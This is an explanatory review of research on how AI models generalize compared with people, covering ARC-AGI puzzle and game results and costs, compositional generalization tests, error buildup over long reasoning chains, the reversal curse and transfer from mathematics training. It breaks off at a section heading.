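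The ARC-AGI-3 games have no worked examples, but a player can get feedback by making a move. A language model can use that feedback to write a small program that predicts what each action will do, and correct the program when a prediction is wrong. It can then test plans in the program before using real moves on them. Dreamer 4 also practised inside a learned model of a game, but it needed thousands of hours of video to learn that model. The language model's programs come from a few dozen or a few hundred moves, plus a great deal of pretraining.

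Schema is a harness built around this idea. The Hacker News commenter westurner quoted its announcement, which reports 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement distinguishes two ways to repair a failed model of the world. When experiments failed to detect the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, Lorentz kept it and adjusted the laws, while Einstein dropped it. A player of an unfamiliar game may likewise need to change its rules for how objects behave, or its idea of which objects are relevant.

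GPT-6 Astra built such programs when ARC Prize let it run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding a path. It then added one for combat and one for predicting the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it wouldn't be fair to compare Astra with them in this setup.

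Much smaller models can play this way too. In mid-2026 ARC Prize awarded the first milestone prize in its ARC-AGI-3 competition to The Duck, an entry by Tufa Labs. It used an open model with 27 billion parameters that wrote and ran Python as it played. Tufa Labs found that its handmade tools hurt performance, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see pictures of the board.

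A strong model may not need an elaborate harness. Strands Agents' *our production sdk hit 99 95 on arc agi 3*, a company blog post, describes an agent that keeps the game's history in a log and looks up the relevant parts. According to the research it builds on, this approach scored similarly to Schema and another specialized harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens.

Frieder's December 2026 competition entry, *No Silver Bullets*, is evidence that a model can adapt to a game without changing its weights. The model kept what it learned about a particular game in its notes and in the guesses it had tested, although its ability to make good guesses must have come from earlier training.

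### Starting almost from nothing

Several researchers have tried to solve the grid puzzles with small networks that were not trained on ordinary text or photographs. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It starts with a rough answer and a set of internal numbers that serve as working memory. It updates the memory several times, uses it to improve the answer, and repeats this process for up to 16 rounds. According to ARC Prize (2025), TRM solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters.

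It's not clear that the repeated improvement is what matters. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the refinement loop contributed a lot in TRM's predecessor, especially during training, while the two-level design it was named for contributed little. But mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got almost the same score as TRM from an ordinary small transformer with no loop. mvakde also objects to the figure of 7 million parameters for TRM, because TRM trains more than 100 million additional weights that store information about individual puzzles.

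mvakde's network cost 67 cents to train and run, using one graphics card for an hour and a half. It learned from the examples of all the puzzles together, including the test puzzles, whose answers remained hidden. When mvakde trained it on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%. CompressARC, a network with just 76,000 parameters, also reaches 20% by training on one puzzle at a time. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the theory that a short description has to capture the rule. Solving a fifth of the puzzles is impressive for a system trained on only a few grids, but most of the performance of mvakde's network depended on training on other puzzles.

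Another network, VARC, treats the grids as pictures. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) reports that it reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 after training only on ARC data, including hundreds of thousands of extra examples that a program had generated from the training puzzles. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) removed the extra examples and varied how much VARC and TRM trained beforehand and on each test puzzle. Without the earlier training, VARC's best score fell only from 40% to 35.5%, but TRM's fell from 37.5% to 19.6%.

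Both networks always did better with more practice on the test puzzle. In the longer practice runs, the network saw altered copies of a typical puzzle's three examples about 300,000 times, 20 times as often as in the shorter runs. This typically raised the score by 5 or 6 percentage points and increased the time per puzzle from about 2 minutes to between 22 and 30. The network had only three examples to learn from, so by sample count it was as efficient as a person, but a person needs far fewer repetitions.

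*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) estimates that fully training such a model takes about 750,000 updates, while the contest hardware allowed only about 15,000 smaller ones. It therefore proposes training the network on public puzzles in advance and adapting it during the contest, so the network would not start the contest from scratch.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors that draw on basic knowledge all people share. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each. Combining it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard,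 so the two seem to solve partly different puzzles.

AlexNot learned nothing in advance, but its designers built in a lot of knowledge, as the designers of EMPA did for simple video games. Case and Danger also point out that unlimited brute force could solve any puzzle without intelligence, but AlexNot did so little computation that brute force is a poor explanation of its score.

These small systems all do much worse on the harder test, ARC-AGI-2. TRM, mvakde's network and AlexNot score between 7% and 13%, while GPT-6.2, with its broad pretraining, scores 95.8%. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles often combine several rules, and a system that lacks the concepts to combine apparently can't make up for that by practicing on three examples. Some of the difference may also come from practice on similar puzzles.

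### What it costs, compared with people

The price of a grid puzzle varies by a factor of almost a million:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Set | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| AlexNot (2026) | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 |
| NVARC (2025) | 24.0% | Private | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 31% | Semi-private | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop (2025) | 54% | Semi-private | $31 |
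| GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's refinement loop (2025) | 75% | Public | Under $8 |

Poetiq's loop made Gemini 3 Pro 38 times more expensive. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that, within weeks, a newer model got a much better result for about a quarter of that price, although on the public puzzles. The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes 2.3 minutes, which would cost about $3 at the hourly rate ARC Prize paid the people who tested its games.

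ARC Prize's figures allow a more direct comparison for the games. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game costs about $35, including the bonus.

GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. The benchmark has 110 games that aren't public, so the run cost at least $171 per game, about five times the cost of a person. The cost per game was higher if the run covered only some of those games.

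ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a brain uses per attempted game would cost only 0.067 cents as electricity. But Astra's price and a person's fee both cover more than electricity, so comparing those two seems fairer. Neither amount includes the cost of pretraining Astra or raising the person.

Astra cost less to run and scored higher when it thought longer. With the standard harness, a run at maximum reasoning effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, while a run with effort set to "none" cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%. Every move costs money, and the model probably wastes fewer moves when it thinks before moving. Here computation replaced trial and error, so the model needed less experience of the game.

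### Is this generalization, or a substitute for it?

One view is that this kind of adaptation counts as generalization. The model starts with the same few examples as a person and reaches the right answer to a case it hasn't seen, so the model and the procedure together have generalized in the ordinary sense. People also try out ideas before answering a hard puzzle, and the time they take doesn't count against their solution.

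The other view is that the procedure uses computation in place of a skill that people have and the model lacks. The 300,000 presentations are the best evidence for this. So is the large contribution of rotation and recolouring, since researchers, not the model, knew that those changes leave the puzzle's logic intact. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives a similar example for games. Software written specifically for ARC-AGI-3 raised an agent's score on the public games from 50% to 71% and roughly quadrupled its cost, while a general change to the instructions raised the score only to 52%.

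This objection applies less to the strongest systems of late 2026. Astra invented its own notation and wrote its own tools, and The Duck did better without its developers' tools. When a model works out how to investigate a game, it makes sense to credit it with the result. Astra also needed almost no extra reasoning when its memory was intact.

A more serious limit is that search needs a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI could reliably automate a type of task if the model knew enough about the field and the task gave feedback that a computer could check. ARC's examples and games provide such feedback, as do many programming and mathematics problems. But it may be unclear for years whether a strategy for a new business is good.

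Adaptation can also work without such checks. Test-time training needs worked examples but no way to check its final answer, and it helped on most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks where it made a noticeable difference. But its 7-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard is small compared with what search with such checks has achieved on ARC. People also do worse without feedback, though none of these experiments measured by how much.

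People also keep what they learn. After a week of ARC puzzles, a person would probably solve new ones faster, even if the benefit didn't extend much beyond ARC. But test-time training usually discards its adapter after each puzzle. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether an agent built on Kimi K3.1 Pro could do better by storing what it learned from a series of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles or ARC-AGI-3 games. This saved no measurable effort compared with wiping the agent's memory each time. Keeping earlier examples did help, but only when the same task came back.

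## Can networks recombine known parts as people do?

Someone who knows the words "skip" and "twice" can understand "skip twice" without having heard the words together. Compositional generalization is this ability to understand or produce new combinations of known parts. People need it constantly, because most sentences they hear are new to them.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot recombine known parts as people do and are therefore poor models of the mind. They pointed out that human thought has systematicity, which means that people who can understand one thing can also understand others built from the same parts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) states the general principle that anyone who can understand *aRb*, where *R* is a relation between two things, can also understand *bRa*. For example, everyone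 who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John".

A symbolic system, such as an ordinary computer program, stores "John", "Mary" and "saw" separately and has a rule for combining them, so if it can build "John saw Mary", it can also build "Mary saw John". Some ARC solvers search through programs that recombine parts in the same way. But a network consists of units that activate one another to varying degrees, and this structure doesn't guarantee that a network that handles one sentence will handle the other.

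*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the argument as a dilemma. If networks can't recombine parts as people do, they are wrong as models of the mind. If they can, they may just be implementing a symbolic system, much as transistors implement a program, in which case the symbols explain the behaviour. But whether people generalize better depends only on behaviour, so a network that recombined parts as well as people do would remove this human advantage even if it were implementing a symbolic system.

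Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) describes two replies from defenders of networks. One is that human thought is less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, and the other is that better-designed networks can be more systematic. There is now experimental evidence for both.

### How many examples do separate parts save?

Suppose a robot has to learn commands such as "jump twice before the bell" and "crawl slowly after the bell". With 10 verbs, 10 modifiers such as "twice" and 10 connectives such as "before", there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 commands. A learner that stores whole phrases has to see all 1,000, because knowing "jump twice before the bell" doesn't help it with "jump twice after the bell".

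A learner that treats the parts separately has only 30 meanings to learn. It can start with one command and then see what happens when one word changes. Nine more verbs, nine more modifiers and nine more connectives bring the total to 28 commands, from which it can work out the other 972. If it can already tell which part of the behaviour goes with which word, 10 commands are enough, since 10 commands can contain all 30 words. In general, with $K$ slots and $n$ words for each, the learners need

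$$n^K \ \text{examples for whole phrases} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 + K(n-1)\ \text{examples for separate parts}.$$

A fourth slot with 10 words would raise the first number to 10,000 but the second only to 37. This reduction depends on each word contributing the same thing in every combination. A learner that assumed this would misunderstand the idiom "kick the bucket".

Real networks fall somewhere in between. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that learned a third of the possible commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. After learning 60 of 180 commands, it succeeded at 85.1% of the unfamiliar ones. After learning 16 of 48, it succeeded at only 29%. Nine well-chosen commands would have been enough for a learner that treated the parts separately, but the robot apparently needed many more before it began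 to treat them that way.

### The early tests

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands in simplified English, and a network has to turn each one into a sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | turn left, jump |
| turn left twice | turn left, turn left |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk |
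| jump around right | turn right, jump, turn right, jump, turn right, jump, turn right, jump |

They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and withheld different kinds of commands for the test:

| Commands withheld from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---:|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, when training stopped at 22 | 20.8% |
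| All combinations with "turn left", which appeared only by itself | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", which appeared only by itself | 1.2% |

When the withheld commands were chosen at random, one network design got about 93% of them right after seeing only 4% of the commands, or roughly 840. But the same design got 0.08% right on combinations with "jump", although it had learned "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice". Doing well on random commands after few examples therefore didn't show that it had learned what "twice" means.

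"Turn left" was easier because commands such as "walk left" also involve turning left, so the network had been trained on that action in many contexts. Some mistakes were still strange. For example, one network could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Accuracy on "jump" rose to 38.3% after the network saw eight combinations that included the word, and to 88.4% after 32. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would need no such examples. But people already know that "jump" and "walk" are the same kind of word, while the network had little evidence of this. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a response to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization.

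Results were similar for more natural sentences. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) had networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. The networks got 96–99% right on familiar kinds of sentences but only 16–35% on new combinations. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" might appear only as the object of a sentence in training, but as the subject in the test. Some of the failures had little to do with meaning, though. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that incidental details of how the formulas were written strongly affected performance.

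These results come from small networks trained on a single artificial dataset, so they are weak evidence about current language models. GPT-6.2, for example, can solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which often combine several rules. The early tests are still useful because they show what kind of training makes a network systematic.

### People and a network learn the same made-up words

For decades the debate relied mostly on thought experiments about what people can do. For their 2023 study, Lake and Baroni tested 25 people on made-up words, some of which stood for coloured circles and others for ways of arranging them. The meanings varied from person to person, but in one version they were:

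| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | A red, green or blue circle | dax → red |
| fep | Show the circle before it three times | dax fep → red, red, red |
| blicket | Alternate the circles on either side | wif blicket dax → green, red, green |
| kiki | Swap what comes before and after | dax kiki lug → blue, red |

People saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and had to work out 10 new instructions. An instruction could combine several of the words. To follow "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a person first works out "wif blicket dax" (green, red, green), then puts the blue circle for "lug" in front.

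People got 80.7% right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave one circle for each word, as if "fep" were the name of a colour. With "kiki", they sometimes kept the circles in the order of the words instead of swapping them.

Another 29 people had to guess the meanings of unfamiliar instructions without examples. Seventeen of them used one circle per word, kept the circles in the order of the words, and gave different words different meanings. All three patterns are common in natural languages, so expecting them probably helps in learning one, but the first two led to wrong answers in the main test. People are therefore less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument suggests.

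Lake and Baroni then trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small artificial languages. Each had a randomly generated grammar, and a word could mean different things in different languages, so the network couldn't rely on memorized meanings and had to learn to work them out from the examples in its input. This is called meta-learning. They then fixed the network's weights and tested it on the language that people had learned, which was not in its training data.

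In the best of several training runs, the network's preferred answer was right every time. The researchers also sampled from its possible answers, to compare their variety with people's:

| | People | Network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

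The researchers had put human-like errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them, so the network's similar errors are less impressive than they look. The perfect score is better evidence that an ordinary network can learn to be systematic.

The same approach also solved many of the problems in the older tests. On the SCAN commands with "jump", the error rate fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%. On the COGS sentences that used words in new ways, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network failed on every command in the SCAN test of longer sequences and every sentence in the three parts of COGS that involve new sentence structures.

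Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when it makes a new task resemble the practice tasks as a whole, even if the particular items are new. It doesn't help with kinds of novelty that were absent from the practice tasks. This is the main objection Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) raise in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They found that the network struggled to learn rules that differed even slightly from those in its training, and they conclude that networks still haven't met the challenge. If people can learn those rules as easily as the original ones, they have a real advantage over networks.

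Both the people and the network learned the test language from 14 examples. But the network had practised repeatedly on up to 2.4 million examples and questions from other languages, while the people had used at least one natural language all their lives. The researchers suggest that children may also improve through practice, but don't claim that children learn to combine words as the network did.

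*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports similar success with combinations of colours and animals. Like people, the network also did better after meta-learning when examples of the same kind came in blocks rather than mixed.

### Do bigger networks and more data help?

*-CFQ* (2020) reported that compositional generalization remained hard at every training set size tested, although more data kept helping. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that scale can solve the problem under the right conditions.

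Researchers built artificial tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set, much as a command combines words. They then trained simple networks, not specially designed to handle parts, on some of the combinations. The networks did better on unseen combinations as they got larger and trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Transformers needed relatively fewer training tasks than the simpler networks, so a network's design still affects how much data it needs.

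Larger networks did better, even though they can also memorize more. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can handle all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The number of combinations grows much faster, so memorizing them soon becomes the more complicated solution.

The training tasks have to cover the modules properly, though:

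- Every module has to appear in training. A network can't combine a verb it has never seen.
- The modules can't fall into groups that never mix. If five of the robot's verbs appeared only with five of the modifiers, and the other verbs only with the other modifiers, the training data could fit several different rules for mixing them.
- No module should be very rare. A few very common ones did no harm.

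Researchers can ensure all this with artificial data. With real data, they usually don't know what the modules are, and Redhardt and colleagues say it is still an open question which training sets would be good enough.

They also found that when a network handled new combinations well, a simple decoder could identify the task's modules from the network's internal activity. Image generators showed the same pattern with prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Fodor and Pylyshyn might take this as a sign that successful networks do represent parts separately.

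A high score on unseen combinations can also be misleading. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new combination may do the same thing as an old one. For example, sorting the letters of a word and then picking the most common one gives the same result as picking the most common letter and then sorting. A network that has learned one sequence can get the other right without combining anything.

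The researchers trained small transformers to apply several such functions in a row and give only the final answer. Accuracy was close to zero when no test sequence had the same overall effect as a training sequence, and about 80% when all of them did. In another test, each function was a random substitution table, so no two sequences were equivalent, and these networks got nothing right even with only two functions.

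Networks that learned to write down the result after each function did almost perfectly on the same sequences. Writing out the steps turns an unfamiliar combination into a series of familiar steps. But these networks did worse when a sequence was much longer or shorter than those in training, or when functions appeared in positions where they had been rare.

The networks in the study by Redhardt and colleagues succeeded without producing intermediate steps. This may be because their modules were added together, while in the transformer experiments each function took the previous function's output as its input.

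### What happens as steps are added?

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when trained to write out every step. They concluded that the models were matching parts of a calculation to ones they had seen, instead of learning the procedure.

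A model can also know the procedure and still fail because of occasional slips. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and any slip ruins the answer, then its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. The number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is therefore

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that a 99.9% accurate model would solve a 1,023-step puzzle only 36% of the time. Falling accuracy on long problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can't combine steps.

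Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two explanations by giving models the whole procedure. Each model received a list of words and a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and only had to look up the numbers and add them. Models that answered immediately couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps.

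The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't always. Models without reasoning made more mistakes when the record of their earlier answers contained mistakes. The reasoning models in that experiment didn't have this problem.

Tests from 2026 show large improvements, but errors still increase with the number of steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models correctly multiplied numbers of up to eight digits more than half the time, though every model failed at 15 digits.

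Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a list of statements such as "a equals b" and "b equals c", then asked whether two of the variables were equal. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning was wrong about 4% of the time when one statement gave the answer, 58% when it had to connect two statements, and 85% when it had to connect three. The right answer in those cases was always yes, so the model must usually have said no when it had to connect statements. With reasoning turned on, it was wrong at most about 1% of the time, even with 144 variables, and so was GPT-5-mini.

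An older reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had an error rate of 0.04% for chains of three statements and 0.78% for chains of seven. The rate rose about twentyfold, but it would have only slightly more than doubled if errors had been independent and equally likely at each step. The larger increase may be because longer chains are also harder to find among the other statements.

These studies didn't test people on the same long chains. Someone adding 2,000 numbers without a calculator would almost certainly make a mistake, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't add. The results show where models become unreliable, but not that people would do better.

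The evidence is better for a difference in how models learn to combine skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained small language models to edit lists and other data structures. Some models practised single operations, such as inserting a 4 into a list, while others practised sequences, such as inserting one number, deleting another and then inserting a third. Practising sequences usually made models better at single operations too, but practising single operations helped little with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions.

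The researchers attribute this partly to errors building up and partly to a sequence producing lists unlike those the model practised on. By contrast, the adults in Thalmann and Schulz's review could add two separately learned patterns on the first attempt. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. But if larger models also need to practise the combinations, developers will need much more training data than they would to teach the basic skills alone.

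## Does what a model learns carry over to new uses and domains?

Someone who learns that Saturn is smaller than Jupiter can also say that Jupiter is bigger than Saturn, without being taught the fact in that form. This transfer from one use of a fact to another is very small compared with becoming a better programmer by practising mathematics. Language models sometimes fail at the smaller transfer but manage the larger one. This depends partly on whether they learned something through changes to their weights or from their input.

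### Teaching people and models the same facts

Most comparisons can't control what people and models learned beforehand. The psychologists Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), reduced this problem by teaching both the same made-up facts. They ranked Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by imaginary skill at chess. The learners never saw the ranking, only eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in it, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein". Each of the four neighbouring pairs had a "better" and a "worse" statement, with the two names always in the same order. The test covered all 40 possible statements, including reversed ones and ones about people who weren't neighbours.

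The 72 human participants went through the eight statements 20 times, with feedback after each answer. The researchers fine-tuned three language models, each with about 70 billion parameters, on the same statements. In a separate experiment, they put the statements in the models' input instead.

People needed about ten rounds to pass 90% accuracy on the eight statements, while the fine-tuned models needed 35, though that number depends on the training settings. On the test, people scored 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most would expect, and 86% when it didn't. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%. The models' scores overstate how well they generalized, because a fifth of the test repeated the original eight statements, which they had learned perfectly. On the other questions, they got about 73% and 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The models did no better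 than guessing on reversed statements.

The comparison favours people somewhat. Every model learned the eight statements, but a quarter of the participants didn't learn them well enough, so the researchers left those participants out. The people left out might have generalized worse than the rest.

When the statements were in their input, the models passed 90% within two rounds and generalized better than after fine-tuning. They still did worse than people, especially on pairs one or two places further apart when the ranking conflicted with what they would expect.

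Of the 54 people who remained, 37 reported having the full ranking in mind during the test, although nobody had told them to work it out. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others and answered faster, especially on questions about people who weren't next to each other in the ranking. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models the finished ranking as a single line of text, it answered almost perfectly. The model could use the ranking but hadn't worked it out from the separate statements.

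A ranking is useful because it is so compact. For a chain of $n$ names, the learner sees

$$2(n-1)\ \text{statements, out of}\ 2n(n-1)\ \text{that the test could ask about.}$$

With five names, that is 8 out of 40. With 100 names, it would be 198 out of 19,800, but the ranking would still list only 100 names.

The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may well write out the ranking for themselves. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those notes aren't evidence that ordinary fine-tuning now produces such representations in a model's weights.

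### Why the same fact generalizes differently from weights and from context

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure on reversed statements in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the models were given the description and asked for the name, they were no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

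The way these models train explains much of this. A standard language model learns to predict the next word, so a sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains it to get from the name to the film, but not from the film to the name. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% on one reversal task where Llama got 0%. Fine-tuning Llama differently raised its score by about 70 points.

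*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear rarely and a rare fact may appear in only one order. Training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within names in their normal order, greatly improved performance on reversed facts.

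A model doesn't have this difficulty when the fact is in its input, because it can look up the sentence by either name. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash when it had the material in its input and when it was fine-tuned on it. In one test, the model had to pick the right name from four for the invented celebrities. With all 3,600 training examples in its input, it was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost never right, although guessing would give 25%. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, since those were the names it had learned to produce.

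The difference was smaller for facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Here fine-tuning alone did better than guessing on reversed facts, perhaps because the model could work out the answer from related facts. Putting the documents in the input still worked better for reversals and for combining two facts. But it helped very little when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else.

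Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to get some of the benefits of context through fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, then read each document with the rest of the training set and write down what followed from the combination. They added this text to the training data. On the celebrity questions, the fine-tuned model did about as well as it did with all the documents in its input, and on some other tests it did better.

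This uses computation, not outside facts, to make the existing facts easier to use. The rankers did much the same when they worked out the order while learning. But listing inferences is less compact than forming a ranking, and could take up to 19,800 statements for 100 names. The researchers also had to set up the process and show the model examples of reversals, while many people in the chess experiment did the equivalent without being asked.

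### Does practice in mathematics improve other skills?

Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning with mathematics and programming problems because a computer can check the answers. If this training improves a model's reasoning in general, developers need less practice data for other fields.

The best evidence that learning carries over to new domains comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 30% to 41% on a programming test and from 43% to 58% on graduate-level science questions. Its average on four tests that require little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, rose from 46% to 53%. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate another model's worked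 solutions also improved its mathematics, but cut its average on those four tests to 21%.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They tested 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains the models were trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other domains. They also trained copies of one small model separately on mathematics, code and knowledge questions. Training on mathematics improved results on code, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved results in subjects such as law, finance and medicine.

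When training on one subject greatly improves a model's performance on another, the gain may not come from what it learned about the first. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training it instead on 5,000 conversation prompts, with another model grading the replies, raised the score to 82.3%. Since conversation helped about as much as mathematics, the model probably didn't improve by applying mathematical knowledge to code. More likely, both kinds of training made it better at using abilities it already had. Conversation training helped more with open-ended replies, where the model trained on conversation won 61% of comparisons and the one trained on mathematics won 30%.

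Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the effect also depends on the model. They used the same 48,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT:

| Test | Qwen before and after | Gemma before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0% → 25.2% | 17.4% → 21.8% |
| Planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
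| Graduate-level science | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Using software tools | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Questions in a conversation | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| Following instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

The planning scores also show how much a measured gain depends on measuring the starting point properly. Huan and colleagues ran the same test on the same original Qwen model but reported a score of 10.7% rather than 54.3%. Both studies scored the trained model at about 65%, so Huan and colleagues found a gain of 55 points and the other study found a gain of 12. A model that hasn't learned to answer in the expected form can fail a test it has the ability to pass, and learning the form then looks like transfer.

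To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. Suppose it can approach a problem with strategy A or strategy B, and practice on mathematics multiplies the odds that it uses A there by $m$. In the simplest version of their theory, the odds of A on a new task become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times m^{c},$$

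where $c$ measures how much the model's internal features for the new task overlap with those for the mathematics problems. If $m = 16$ and $c = 0.5$, the odds rise by a factor of 4. A model that used A half the time will then use it 80% of the time. If A is the right strategy for the new task, its success rate could rise from 50% to 80%. If only B works, the rate could fall to 20%. The same training can therefore help on one task and hurt on another that overlaps with it just as much.

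The researchers checked this by comparing Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts. Those strategies weren't necessarily new. If the original model used a strategy 2% of the time, there would be about a 72% chance of it not appearing in 16 attempts.

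All these experiments used fairly small models, and none tested people. Practice in one field rarely improves people's performance in a distant one either, so mixed results for models don't by themselves show a human advantage.

### Do open mathematical problems require more than wide reading?

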